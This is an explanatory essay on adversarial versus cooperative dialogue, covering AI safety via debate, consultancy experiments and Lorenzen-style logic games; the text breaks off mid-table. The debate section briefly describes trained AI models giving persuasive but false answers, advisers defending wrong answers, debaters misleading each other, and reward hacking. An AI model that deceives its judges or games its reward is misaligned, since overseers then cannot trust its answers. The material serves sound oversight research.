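# Competitive and cooperative models of dialogue, and what they mean for AI debate

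## What can be competitive in a dialogue

Theories of argument describe how people support, question and criticise claims in dialogue. Some use a contest model, which treats a dialogue as a game in which a proponent defends a claim, an opponent challenges it, and one wins what the other loses. Others use a cooperative model, in which the parties pursue a shared goal even when they disagree, such as finding out whether the claim is true. Philosophers have argued over the two models for decades. Since 2018 the choice has also had practical importance for AI safety, because one proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors is to have two of them argue in front of a judge.

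Suppose A has written a program and claims that it sorts every list correctly, and B doubts it. B can refute the claim with a single bad result, for example if the program turns the list 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, losing the repeated number. The claim covers infinitely many lists, so A cannot establish it by running examples and needs a general argument about how the program works. B also does not have to believe that the program is faulty. Stevens and Cohen (2020) point out in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* that an opponent can test the case for a claim without defending the contrary claim.

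A dialogue can be adversarial in the speakers' manner, the roles they take or the rewards they stand to gain, and people who use the word may mean any of these.

### Manner, roles and rewards

Manner is how the parties treat each other. B can ask politely whether A has tried a list with repeats, or sneer that nothing A writes ever works; the list 2, 1, 2 refutes the claim either way. In 1999 the philosopher Trudy Govier called rudeness, name-calling and failure to listen "ancillary" adversariality, to distinguish them from a minimal opposition that she thought was part of all argument. In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality* (2021), she finds flaws in her defence of that view. Good manners are also weak evidence of good intentions. Stevens and Cohen observe that an arguer can insist on civility in order to win, because the other party must then choose between seeming mean and losing authority.

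Roles are the jobs that the parties do. A proponent looks for reasons to support a side chosen in advance, and an opponent looks for objections to it. According to *The attraction of the ideal has no traction on the real* (Stevens and Cohen, 2018), people fall into these roles by default but can leave them for more cooperative ones. A and B could stop defending and attacking and go through the code together. Somebody would still have to raise objections, but they wouldn't have to be an opponent. For example, B might notice that repeated numbers disappear and also suggest a fix.

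Rewards are what each party gets from each way the dialogue can end. If A wins a prize when the program survives B's scrutiny, and B wins it when the program fails, their rewards are opposed. If they own the company that is about to sell the program, both gain from the right verdict, whichever it is. The nearest notion in Stevens and Cohen's 2020 paper is the adversarial attitude, which means arguing in order to win. But an attitude belongs to the arguer rather than to the arrangement in which the arguer works. People sometimes want badly to win when nothing is at stake, and sometimes don't care about a prize. The difference matters more with AI systems, because a designer can write the reward down as a formula but not the attitude that training will produce.

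Roles, rewards and manner vary independently. A devil's advocate has an opposed role but a shared goal. The Catholic Church gave the office its name in 1587, when it appointed a lawyer to argue against each proposed saint, so that flaws in the case would come out and the Church could decide correctly. Stevens and Cohen compare such a person to a boxer's sparring partner, whose punches may feel like an opponent's but who is on the boxer's side. Two barristers have opposed rewards, since only one of their clients can win, but they may address each other with perfect courtesy. Two co-owners of the sorting program who shout at each other over the repeated numbers have a hostile manner but a shared reward. Two reviewers competing for a single bounty, paid to whoever reports a fault first, have opposed rewards but not opposed roles, since both look for faults and neither defends the program.

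In practice the layers affect one another. A person who plays devil's advocate risks losing face if the objections fail, and Stevens and Cohen think that the wish to win then easily crowds out the wish to help. Terzian and Corbalán (2024) note in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force* that the role has a bad reputation outside universities. They make this point against a literature that presumes the role is beneficial. Opposed rewards can also undermine a cooperative move. Some courts require lawyers to disclose evidence to each other, a rule meant to make the contest less adversarial, but lawyers have exploited it by sending the other side more documents than its client can afford to have read.

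### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe rewards exactly. Suppose A's program loses repeated numbers and crashes on an empty list. A has time to repair one fault before B inspects the program, and B has time for one test. Neither sees the other's choice. Under contest rules, A wins a point from B if the program passes the test, and B wins a point from A if it fails. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

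| Contest rewards | B tests repeats | B tests the empty list |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs repeats | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A repairs the empty list | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one party's gain is exactly the other's loss. It has the same structure as Matching Pennies, a standard example in *Game Theory Week 1*, university course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham. If the winner instead received 1 and the loser 0, each cell would add up to one, and the game would be constant-sum. The two should still play the same way, because adding a fixed amount to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change how that player's options compare. Jackson and colleagues accordingly treat "zero-sum" and "constant-sum" as names for one class of games.

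An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The contest has no equilibrium in which both players make fixed choices. If A is sure to repair the repeats, B does best to test the empty list. But then A would do better to repair the empty list, B would switch to testing the repeats, and the cycle would start again. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose at random with equal odds, which gives both an average of zero.

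If A and B keep the same moves and roles but own the program together, they want both faults dealt with, one by A's repair and the other by B's test.

| Shared rewards | B tests repeats | B tests the empty list |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs repeats | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A repairs the empty list | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game is an extreme case of a non-zero-sum game because the players' payoffs are identical. It has two equilibria in fixed choices, one for each way of dividing the work. It also has a worse equilibrium, in which both players choose by tossing a coin. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but they cover both faults only half the time. So even partners with the same reward can get stuck in a poor equilibrium.

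B is an inspector testing the same program in both games, but the change in rewards also changes whether B should believe A. In the second game, A can say beforehand which fault A will repair, and B should believe it because both gain if B does. In the contest, a true announcement would let B win the point, so A has reason to mislead B, and B has reason to ignore anything A says about the repair.

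Many disputes lie between these extremes. If the repeated numbers are the tedious half of the job and each would rather leave them to the other, A and B still gain by dividing the work but disagree over who does which half. "Non-zero-sum" describes both this case and the one where interests are fully shared, so the term alone does not imply that there is no conflict.

### Debate between AI systems

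Developers train many AI systems by having people score their outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. This depends on the scorers recognising good answers. If they cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training will favour answers that sound true. Someone who can check a ten-line sorting program might be unable to check one of a hundred thousand lines, even with an explanation attached. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

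Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to use AI systems against this weakness in their supervisors. The simplest version of their game runs as follows:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
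5. The verdict fixes a zero-sum reward, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

The debate is mainly for training. After that, users can take the answer from step 2 and skip the argument. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, gives the example of choosing the best place for a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have compared every destination in the world, but may well be able to check a claim about passports. Checking is even easier in the sorting dispute, because anyone can run the program on the list 2, 1, 2 once a debater has named it.

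Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium of this game, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They supported this hope with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. They said that experiments would have to show whether it holds for human judges.

Later versions often use a weaker AI model as the judge, to stand in for people who oversee a stronger system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a debater called Alice solves a mathematics problem, and a critic called Bob, the same model under different instructions, examines her solution. A smaller model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is r, the fraction of votes she wins, and Bob's is 1 − r, so if she wins six votes, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25.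 Their rewards always sum to 1, and this constant-sum game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one.

Other experiments are also called debate but have different payoffs. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), each human debater scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. With the judge at even odds, each debater scores −1, for a total of −2. With the judge at 90 to 10, the scores are about −0.15 and −3.32, for a total near −3.5. Every shift in the judge's opinion helps one debater and hurts the other, but the total is not fixed. On average, both would do better with a judge who stays undecided than with one who swings to 90 per cent for either side at random. Two debaters can therefore have opposed rewards at every verdict and still share an interest, in this case in avoiding random swings.

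In multi-agent debate, several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from judged debate because the models have no separate judge to persuade.

### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a dialogue without an opponent, to measure what an opponent contributes. A judge questions a single adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that is right in half of the sessions and wrong in the other half. The judges had to answer questions about short stories that only the debaters and advisers had read. When the debaters and advisers were people, many of them competitive student debaters, judges answered correctly in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were about equally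 accurate in both formats.

Consultancy represents a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the model would argue for a falsehood as readily as for a truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary users are in the position of a consultancy judge when they decide whether to accept one chatbot's answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before reading a debate to 57.6 per cent after it. The accuracy of judges who heard a lone consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

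It is unclear how much credit debate deserves for such results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) consider consultancy a weak rival, likely to lose because half of its advisers argue for the wrong answer. They therefore added two comparisons: direct answering, where the judge gets no help, and open consultancy, where the adviser picks the answer to defend. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all their tasks, but it clearly beat direct answering only where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In open consultancy, judges believed the adviser about as readily when it had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one.

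Consultancy has no opponent, but it is hardly a cooperative dialogue, because an adviser who has to defend the wrong answer is working against the judge. A win for debate over consultancy is therefore evidence that a second adviser helps, but it doesn't show that the second adviser has to be a rival. A second adviser with a shared reward might have identified the same faulty list.

Some experimenters have begun to set the layers separately. Kenton and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards opposed but told Bob either to act as an honest broker who confirms sound solutions or to present the strongest case against Alice. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer under examination, and both debaters can win or lose together. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses debaters who share the same reward, for reducing uncertainty about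 the right answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares joint work on a disagreement with adversarial debate.

Dialogues differ in purpose as well as design. In the logic games of the German philosopher Paul Lorenzen, a contest between a proponent and an opponent defines which formulas are valid. A court needs a verdict, two colleagues need a program that works, and someone training an AI system needs a signal that favours true answers over persuasive ones. For each purpose, one can ask which layer should be competitive: the parties' manner, their roles, or their rewards.

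## How logic games turn validity into winning

In Lorenzen's logic games, a formula is valid if a proponent can defend it whatever an opponent says. Lorenzen presented the idea in Venice in 1958, in a lecture called "Logik und Agon" (logic and contest), and developed it over the following years with Kuno Lorenz. One player wins and the other loses, so the games are a nearly pure example of the contest model.

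Lorenzen first set out to say which mathematical statements have a clear meaning. Krabbe, in *Dialogue Logic Restituted* (2001), explains that Lorenzen sided with the constructivists, who accept a mathematical claim only if somebody can construct what it asserts, but could not follow their account of what "constructive" means. He also thought it too narrow to admit only statements for which people can check any proposed proof. He therefore proposed admitting every statement that two people can argue about under rules that produce a clear winner. Lorenz later defined a proposition in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022), he required a game that ends in a win or a loss after finitely many moves. Anyone can then see who won a particular dialogue, even if nobody has a method for finding out whether the statement is true.

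### The rules of challenge and defence

Each logical word has a rule for challenging a claim that contains it and a rule for defending the claim. In the table, S and T stand for any statements and F for any property.

| Claim | Challenge | Defence | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | Ask for the left or the right half | Assert that half | Challenger |
| S or T | Ask for one of the halves | Assert either half | Defender |
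| S implies T ("if S, then T") | Assert S | Assert T | Nobody |
| not S | Assert S | None | Nobody |
| Every object has F | Name an object | Assert that this object has F | Challenger |
| Some object has F | Ask for an example | Name an object and assert that it has F | Defender |

A player who asserts "S and T" has claimed both halves, so the challenger may pick which one the player must defend. A player who asserts "S or T" has claimed only that one of them holds, and may pick which one to defend. "Every" works like "and", and "some" works like "or", except that the choice is of an object instead of a half. If A asserts that the sorting program from the previous section sorts every list, B picks the list, and will pick 2, 1, 2. If B asserts instead that the program fails on some list, B again picks the list, this time as the defender.

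A player challenges "S implies T" by granting S and waiting for the other player to assert T. A player challenges "not S" by asserting S, and the other player can reply only by challenging S. The table applies to both players, so "or" means the same thing whoever uses it. Lorenzen and Lorenz held that these rules give the logical words their meanings, so understanding "or" means knowing how people challenge and defend claims made with it.

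Other rules, called structural, govern the order of play and the conditions for winning. Authors state them differently. The version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* is for intuitionistic logic, the logic that constructivists use:

1. The proponent opens by asserting the thesis. The players then take turns, and each move challenges an earlier move or defends against an earlier challenge.
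2. The proponent may assert an elementary statement, meaning one with no logical words in it, only if the opponent has already asserted it.
3. A player who faces several unanswered challenges may answer only the latest.
4. A player may answer each challenge only once.
5. The opponent may challenge each of the proponent's assertions only once.

The proponent wins when the opponent has no legal move left. Neither player can challenge an elementary statement, because the table has no entry for one.

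Rule 2, more than any other rule, turns an argument into a test of logic. It stops the proponent, but not the opponent, from introducing facts that the other side might dispute. The proponent can therefore win only with material that the opponent has supplied, so a win does not depend on any facts about the world.

Rule 5 does not apply to the proponent, who could repeat one challenge forever. Walter Felscher, who gave the games their standard mathematical treatment in 1985, allowed endless plays. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each player announces at the start how many repetitions they will use, so every play ends.

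### Two formulas in play

Let p be the statement that A's program keeps repeated numbers, and q the statement that it accepts an empty list. The thesis is "(p and q) implies p".

1. The proponent asserts the thesis.
2. The opponent challenges it by asserting "p and q".
3. The proponent would like to answer with p, but p is elementary and the opponent has not yet asserted it by itself. So the proponent challenges "p and q" and asks for the left half.
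4. The opponent has to assert p.
5. The proponent can now assert p too, which answers the challenge made in move 2.

The opponent cannot challenge p and has already used the one permitted challenge to the thesis, so the proponent wins. A's program loses repeated numbers, so p is false, but this doesn't affect the result because the thesis was only that p follows from "p and q".

The proponent can use the rules for "every" too. For example, the thesis might be that if the program sorts every list, it sorts the list 2, 1, 2. The opponent has to challenge this by asserting that the program sorts every list. The proponent then names the list 2, 1, 2, and the opponent must assert that the program sorts it. The proponent repeats that assertion and wins.

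By contrast, the proponent loses when defending the principle of excluded middle, "p or not p". The opponent asks for one of the halves. The proponent cannot assert p, because the opponent hasn't yet asserted it, and so asserts "not p". The opponent challenges this by asserting p. The proponent then has no move left, because there is no defence for a challenged "not", nobody can challenge the elementary p, and the proponent has already answered the request for one of the halves.

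Relaxing rules 3 and 4 for the proponent gives classical logic, which treats every statement as true or false. The proponent may then answer any earlier challenge, and may answer it more than once. The play begins in the same way, but after the opponent has asserted p, the proponent can return to the request for one of the halves and this time answer p, since the opponent has already asserted it. The opponent has no reply, and the proponent wins.

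This may look like a trick, since the proponent answered one question with "not p" and then with "p". If p is "the program is faulty", the proponent first says that the program is sound, hears the opponent say that it is faulty, and then agrees. At the end, neither player knows which it is. Constructivists object to this because they think anyone who asserts "p or not p" should be able to establish one half. Someone who reasons classically sees no problem, since the thesis was only that one half or the other is true.

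A related law, that p and "not p" are never both true, is winnable under both sets of rules. The opponent has to challenge "not (p and not p)" by asserting "p and not p". The proponent asks for the left half and gets p, asks for the right half and gets "not p", and then challenges "not p" by asserting p, which leaves the opponent with no move. The proponent has to challenge the same assertion twice to win this way, and the intuitionistic rules allow that. They don't let the proponent answer the same challenge twice, which is necessary to win with excluded middle. People who reason classically regard the two laws as equivalent, but this difference in procedure means that only the first is winnable under the intuitionistic rules.

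### From winning a play to having a winning strategy

The proponent can win a play about an invalid thesis if the opponent chooses badly. For example, "p and (p implies p)" is invalid because it is false whenever p is false. If the opponent asks for the right half, the proponent asserts "p implies p", the opponent challenges by asserting p, and the proponent repeats p and wins. If the opponent asks for the left half, the proponent needs to assert p but is not allowed to, and so loses at once.

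The proponent can also lose a play about a valid thesis. "(p and q) or (p implies p)" is valid because its right half always holds. But a proponent who chooses to defend the left half loses, because they have to assert p or q without help from the opponent.

Lorenzen and Lorenz therefore defined validity by a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the other player does. Such a plan is a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice, since the proponent must be ready for each option, and has a single reply wherever the proponent moves. Suppose the thesis is "((not p) or q) implies (p implies q)". The opponent asserts "(not p) or q", the proponent answers with "p implies q", and the opponent challenges that by asserting p. The proponent then asks the opponent to assert one half of "(not p) or q". If the opponent says "not p", the proponent challenges it with p, which the opponent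 has already asserted. If the opponent says q, the proponent asserts q, which answers the challenge to "p implies q". The proponent wins both branches, and there are no others, so the thesis is valid.

When a thesis contains "every", the tree can have infinitely many branches. Suppose the thesis is that if no list crashes the program, then every list fails to crash it. The opponent may name any of infinitely many lists. But the proponent's replies differ only in the name of the list, so one branch about a list nobody has said anything about can stand for all of them. Mathematicians do the same when they begin a proof with "let x be any list". A needed this kind of general argument to defend the program.

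The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two perspectives the play level and the strategy level. The rules of play fix what the logical words mean, and a formula is valid when the proponent has a winning strategy. Anybody can check who won a finished play by looking for a legal move. But no procedure can decide, for every formula containing "every" and "some", whether the proponent has a winning strategy, because no procedure can decide validity for all such formulas.

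### What Felscher proved

Lorenz claimed that the formulas with winning strategies are precisely those that intuitionistic logic can prove, but his argument had gaps. Felscher closed them in 1985. Alama (2013), in *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games*, states the result as an equivalence between three conditions on a formula:

- The formula is intuitionistically valid.
- The proponent has a winning strategy under the basic rules, which are in substance rules 2 to 5 above.
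- The proponent has a winning strategy under the basic rules plus one more, which allows the opponent to react only to the proponent's immediately preceding move.

The proof is constructive. Felscher described one procedure that turns any winning strategy into a formal proof of the thesis, and another that turns any formal proof into a winning strategy. A corresponding theorem holds for the classical rules and classical logic.

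Under the third condition, the opponent may respond only to the last thing said, and so cannot save up an objection or return to an old one. Surprisingly, a thesis that survives every opponent limited in this way also survives every opponent who is free to go back, even though the limited opponents look much weaker. The test is thorough because it considers all possible plays, so a single opponent does not need much room for manoeuvre.

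Felscher's theorem and its classical counterpart turn the choice between intuitionistic and classical logic into a choice between rules of procedure, such as whether an arguer may answer the same challenge twice. Because each logic has its own theorem, neither theorem shows which logic is right, and the choice of rules still needs a justification. Felscher tried to justify the intuitionistic rules from ideas about contention, hypothesis and relevance, but Alama thinks that a compelling account of why these rules are the rational ones is still missing. He also points out that the rules are delicate. In any usable logic, people can infer T from S and "S implies T", so a proponent with winning strategies for both ought to have one for T. Felscher's theorem guarantees this for the standard rules, but there is no such guarantee for rules in general, and even well-motivated changes can produce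 a strange collection of winnable formulas.

### Hintikka's games about truth

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka designed similar games to define truth rather than validity. His two players, often called Eloise and Abelard, argue about a particular collection of objects with known properties. Eloise chooses for "or" and "some", Abelard chooses for "and" and "every", and "not" makes them swap roles. When they reach an elementary statement, the player in Eloise's role wins if it is true of the objects, regardless of who has already asserted it. For the claim that every list has a sorted version, Abelard might name 2, 1, 2 and Eloise would answer with 1, 2, 2. Eloise has a winning strategy exactly when the original sentence is true of those objects (the general proof needs the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory). So a Hintikka game tests whether a sentence is true in one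 situation, while a Lorenzen game tests whether it holds by logic alone. The complexity-theory analogy for AI debate uses the same alternation between a player who picks any object and a player who must respond.

Hintikka interpreted Eloise as "Myself", looking for an object, and Abelard as a hostile Nature that could not be relied on to provide it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Wilfrid Hodges and Jouko Väänänen find this interpretation unconvincing because what Nature wants makes no difference to the game.

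### What the players are trying to do

Hodges had raised the same difficulty about Lorenzen. Logicians could have defined validity with proofs instead of games. If a game is to explain validity and not just restate it, the explanation has to come from the players' purpose, since the proponent is supposed to be trying to win. But then we should be able to describe a realistic situation in which someone is trying to do something intelligible, and doing it is the same as winning the game. Hodges calls the request for such a situation the Dawkins question, after the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had asked whose good the contests in evolutionary theory serve. Hodges thinks Lorenzen never answered it.

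He also doubted that the moves Lorenzen called attacks were attacks. *Logic and Games* compares the game to an oral examination. If a student has to prove "S and T", the examiner can ask for a proof of just S, which makes the task easier. If the student has to prove "S implies T", the examiner can help by offering to assume S and seeing whether the student can get to T from there. The opponent helps the proponent in the same way in the plays above. In "(p and q) implies p", the opponent makes two assertions, and the proponent uses them both to win. Under the classical rules for "p or not p", the opponent's last challenge provides the statement that the proponent was missing.

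Hodges and Krabbe debated these points in two 2001 papers. Hodges concluded that games offer logicians useful metaphors and representations but no real analysis of logical notions, and that some of the usual competitive explanations "simply don't work". In *Ancestor Worship in The Logic of Games*, Woods (2013) is unsure exactly what Hodges was asking. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth without thinking of himself as a player, and nobody would say his work lacked an intelligible aim. Woods thinks the serious question is why anybody should prefer games to other ways of doing logic.

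Another example in *Logic and Games* suggests that a logical opponent need not be an enemy. Infinitely many builders are working on a house, each with one task, such as installing a bath or papering the hall. They take turns to add material. To show that the house can be finished, a mathematician treats each builder in turn as one player and all the others together as the opponent, and proves that the builder can complete the task whatever the others do. Every builder has a winning strategy, and they all win because each is playing a different game. The opponent in these proofs stands for everything that a builder cannot control, so the proofs do not imply that the builders are trying to stop one another.

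### Krabbe's defence of the contest

Krabbe replied by describing a situation that the rules fit. Abelard holds a philosophical position, and Eloise wants to criticise it from within, using only what he accepts. If he is a theist, she might put forward the provocative claim that if God is omnipotent, God can create a stone that God cannot lift. She need not believe this, only maintain that Abelard cannot reject it while keeping his other beliefs. Eloise began as the critic, but she is now the proponent of a thesis and Abelard is the opponent. His theological beliefs are concessions that she may use. He challenges her claim by granting, for the sake of argument, that God is omnipotent, and she must then get him to accept that God can create such a stone.

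This answers Hodges's request for a realistic story, at least for one kind of dispute. Eloise wins by showing Abelard that his own commitments force him to accept her claim. It also makes sense of some of the odder rules. The proponent has to rely on what the opponent has conceded because the purpose is to beat Abelard on his own terms. (Krabbe found the rule about elementary statements awkward all the same. With Else Barth he had replaced it in 1982 with a rule under which a player can win by pointing out that the adversary has already said the thing in dispute.)

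Krabbe accepted that "attack" was the wrong word and wrote of "challenges" instead, which can help the person challenged. He still thought the game competitive, because the players pursue contrary aims. Abelard sometimes helps Eloise because the rules leave him no less helpful move, as happens in many competitive games. The two do cooperate at another level, since both have agreed to use the game to resolve their difference. But a challenge may be less generous than it looks, because when Abelard asks for only one half of an "and" statement, he may be keeping the other half for a second attempt.

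In the original game there is no second attempt. Barth and Krabbe therefore described a longer game, in which the players can go back and try other lines of argument. With Jo Martens, Barth had also distinguished several ways of winning such a discussion, to which Krabbe added one. In order of strength, Eloise might:

1. win a single line of argument;
2. win every line that Abelard can think of;
3. have a winning strategy against anybody who concedes what Abelard conceded;
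4. have such a strategy using only concessions that their whole community accepts;
5. have a winning strategy whatever anybody concedes.

Felscher's theorem concerns only the last of these. Most arguments between people aim for less, and Krabbe saw nothing wrong with that. If Eloise wants to change Abelard's mind, she only needs to meet every objection he has. It is a mistake to exaggerate what an argument has achieved, for example by claiming to have proved a thesis outright after satisfying one critic who happened to concede a great deal.

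Krabbe acknowledged a limitation of his defence, which is that only the proponent argues in his version. Abelard makes concessions and requests, but he gives no reasons against Eloise's claim and defends no rival claim. The situation is more complicated for two scientists with competing explanations or two AI debaters with different answers.

The usual presentation also leaves out the players' preferences. Game theorists normally describe what each player can do and what each player wants to work out how they will play. Dialogical logicians instead put much of the sensible behaviour into the rules, including when to stop. Barth and Krabbe had moved away from this by allowing the loser to end a discussion and acknowledge that the other party has won by rational means. Genot and Jacot (2017), in *Logical Dialogues with Explicit Preference Profiles and Strategy Selection*, went further and found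 preferences that would lead players with limited reasoning power to make the right moves and stop at the right points without the rules requiring it. A mathematical construction cannot show whether people who argue have those preferences.

### Marion's answer from assertion

The philosopher Mathieu Marion looked for the players' purpose in what people do whenever they assert something. Lorenzen had written that asserting a statement commits the speaker to defending it against their partner in dialogue. Marion developed a similar idea, drawing on the philosophers Michael Dummett and Robert Brandom, who held that speakers are responsible for what they assert and that other people may ask them for reasons.

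On this account, the rules of challenge and defence define what a speaker commits to by asserting something. If A asserts that the program sorts every list, A must defend the claim for any list, so B may choose which one to test. If A says only that one of two functions is faulty, A has to show a fault in just one and may choose which. The proponent tries to defend the assertion, and the opponent tests whether the proponent can. Neither has to enjoy winning or want the other to fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marion and others think that such an exchange of reasons can serve a common goal, such as working out what is true.

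This explains the table of logical words better than Krabbe's example does, because it applies to every assertion and not only to criticism of a position. It explains the structural rules less well. Being answerable for "p or not p" does not by itself determine whether a speaker may answer the same question twice, and the difference between the two logics depends on this rule.

Marion also suggested that ancient Greek debates contain part of an answer to Hodges. In the debates that Aristotle analysed, one person defended a thesis and another tried to refute it by asking questions, so winning had an obvious point. Woods took up the suggestion but warned that a contest of words also needs exact rules for each logical word and for the course of play before it counts as a game in the modern sense.

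### Prover and Skeptic

Catarina Dutilh Novaes started from the practice of mathematicians. In *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues* (2020), she argues that Lorenzen and Hintikka both had valuable insights but did not explain deduction satisfactorily, and she proposes a different dialogue. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises, then tries to reach a conclusion step by step. Skeptic can ask why a step follows, or produce a counterexample, a case in which everything granted so far is true and the step is false.

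Her summary of the theory, *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015), calls these dialogues "semi-adversarial". Prover wants to establish the conclusion, and Skeptic wants to block it. But Skeptic's objections also improve the proof, because Prover has to repair the weak steps and explain the obscure ones. Together they produce a proof that neither could have been sure of alone. The Diversity Reading List, a guide to philosophical texts for teachers, describes the exchange as partly adversarial and partly cooperative.

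Her model draws on *Proofs and Refutations*, in which the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos imagined a teacher and students discussing the claim that V − E + F = 2 for solids with flat faces, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. A student then describes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

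Some members of the class want to save the claim by declaring that the hollow cube is not a proper solid. A more productive response is to ask which step of the proof it defeats. The hollow cube's surface is in two separate pieces, so removing one face does not let the class stretch the rest flat. The class can then restrict the claim to solids for which that step works. In one of Lorenzen's games, the student with the counterexample would have won, ending the dialogue. The class instead continues the discussion with a more exact claim and a better understanding of why it holds.

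Most proofs do not look like dialogues because one person writes them down. Dutilh Novaes explains this with the idea of a "built-in opponent", a skeptic whose questions the author anticipates and answers in the proof. French adopts this idea in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism* and treats rules of inference as reflecting the rules of this kind of conversation.

Real people also play the two parts. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dutilh Novaes applied the model to peer review and collaboration among mathematicians. One of her cases was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. After Wiles announced the proof in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. Another case was Edward Nelson's 2011 claim to have proved that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. Nelson withdrew it within days, after Terence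 Tao found the flaw. In the terms of the previous section, these critics had an opposed role but not an opposed reward. Wiles's referee did not gain from Wiles's setback, and both were better off when the repair succeeded.

These cases make Dutilh Novaes's model more realistic than Lorenzen's but less exact. Felscher could prove a theorem because Lorenzen's rules fix every legal move, but nobody can prove in the same way that a referee will ask the right question.

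### Whether the original games were purely adversarial

Dutilh Novaes has argued that Lorenzen's games allow only conflict, which is partly why she replaces them. Others disagree, citing Hodges's observation that some attacks help the adversary, although he meant it as a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus.

Considering the rewards, the moves and the reasons for playing separately resolves much of this disagreement. Lorenz defined the games as zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Individual moves can still help the other side, but in a zero-sum game this isn't evidence of cooperation. The opponent grants "p and q" because there is no other way to challenge the thesis. The rules don't specify why two people would play. They might be enemies, or colleagues who want to know whether a formula is valid.

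Validity doesn't depend on whether the players are competing or cooperating, because a winning strategy has to work against every possible opponent, including one who is lazy, confused or kind. The rules alone determine whether such a strategy exists, even if nobody ever plays the game. Each of the builders can likewise finish their task whatever the others intend.

Players' motives matter when people try to learn from a single play. In versions where every play ends, exactly one of the players has a winning strategy for any given thesis. So if the thesis is not valid, some plan of objections defeats every defence, and an opponent who knows and follows it will win. A single play between two perfect players who both want to win would therefore show whether the thesis is valid. A play between weaker or less committed players shows much less. For example, a proponent could beat a careless opponent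 while defending "p and (p implies p)", which is not valid.

An opponent who wants to win has reason to look for the best objection, but so does a colleague who wants the right verdict, because asking for the left half of "p and (p implies p)" is also the quickest way to find out that the formula is not valid. The test works only if the opponent will find the fatal challenge when there is one. The mathematics does not determine whether rivalry or a shared goal is more likely to produce such an opponent, and the answer may differ between mathematicians, barristers and trained AI systems.

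The games are also of little help with arguments over facts. In the standard version nobody can question an elementary statement, and critics have complained that such dialogues lack real content. Some later versions let the opponent ask for the grounds of an elementary statement. Krabbe's own extension lets the proponent introduce new material, which the opponent must then challenge or concede, but this does not change which theses have winning strategies. Prakken, who studies formal models of argument, notes that a dialogue in Lorenzen's logic determines whether a statement follows from others already given, which is not the same as persuading somebody who disputes it. A and B could use such a dialogue to settle whether the program's correctness follows from the claims in its documentation. To find out whether those claims are true, they would still have to run the program on the list 2,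 1, 2.

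## Persuasion, inquiry and understanding as goals of dialogue

Lorenzen's rules describe one kind of game, but people talk to each other for many purposes. In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by the situation that starts them, what each party wants, and what the parties want together. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, explain the six main types:

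| Type | Starting situation | Each party's aim | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting opinions | Persuade the other | Resolve the conflict by argument |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof or destroy one | Gain knowledge and agree on it |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Get the best terms for oneself | Make a deal |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
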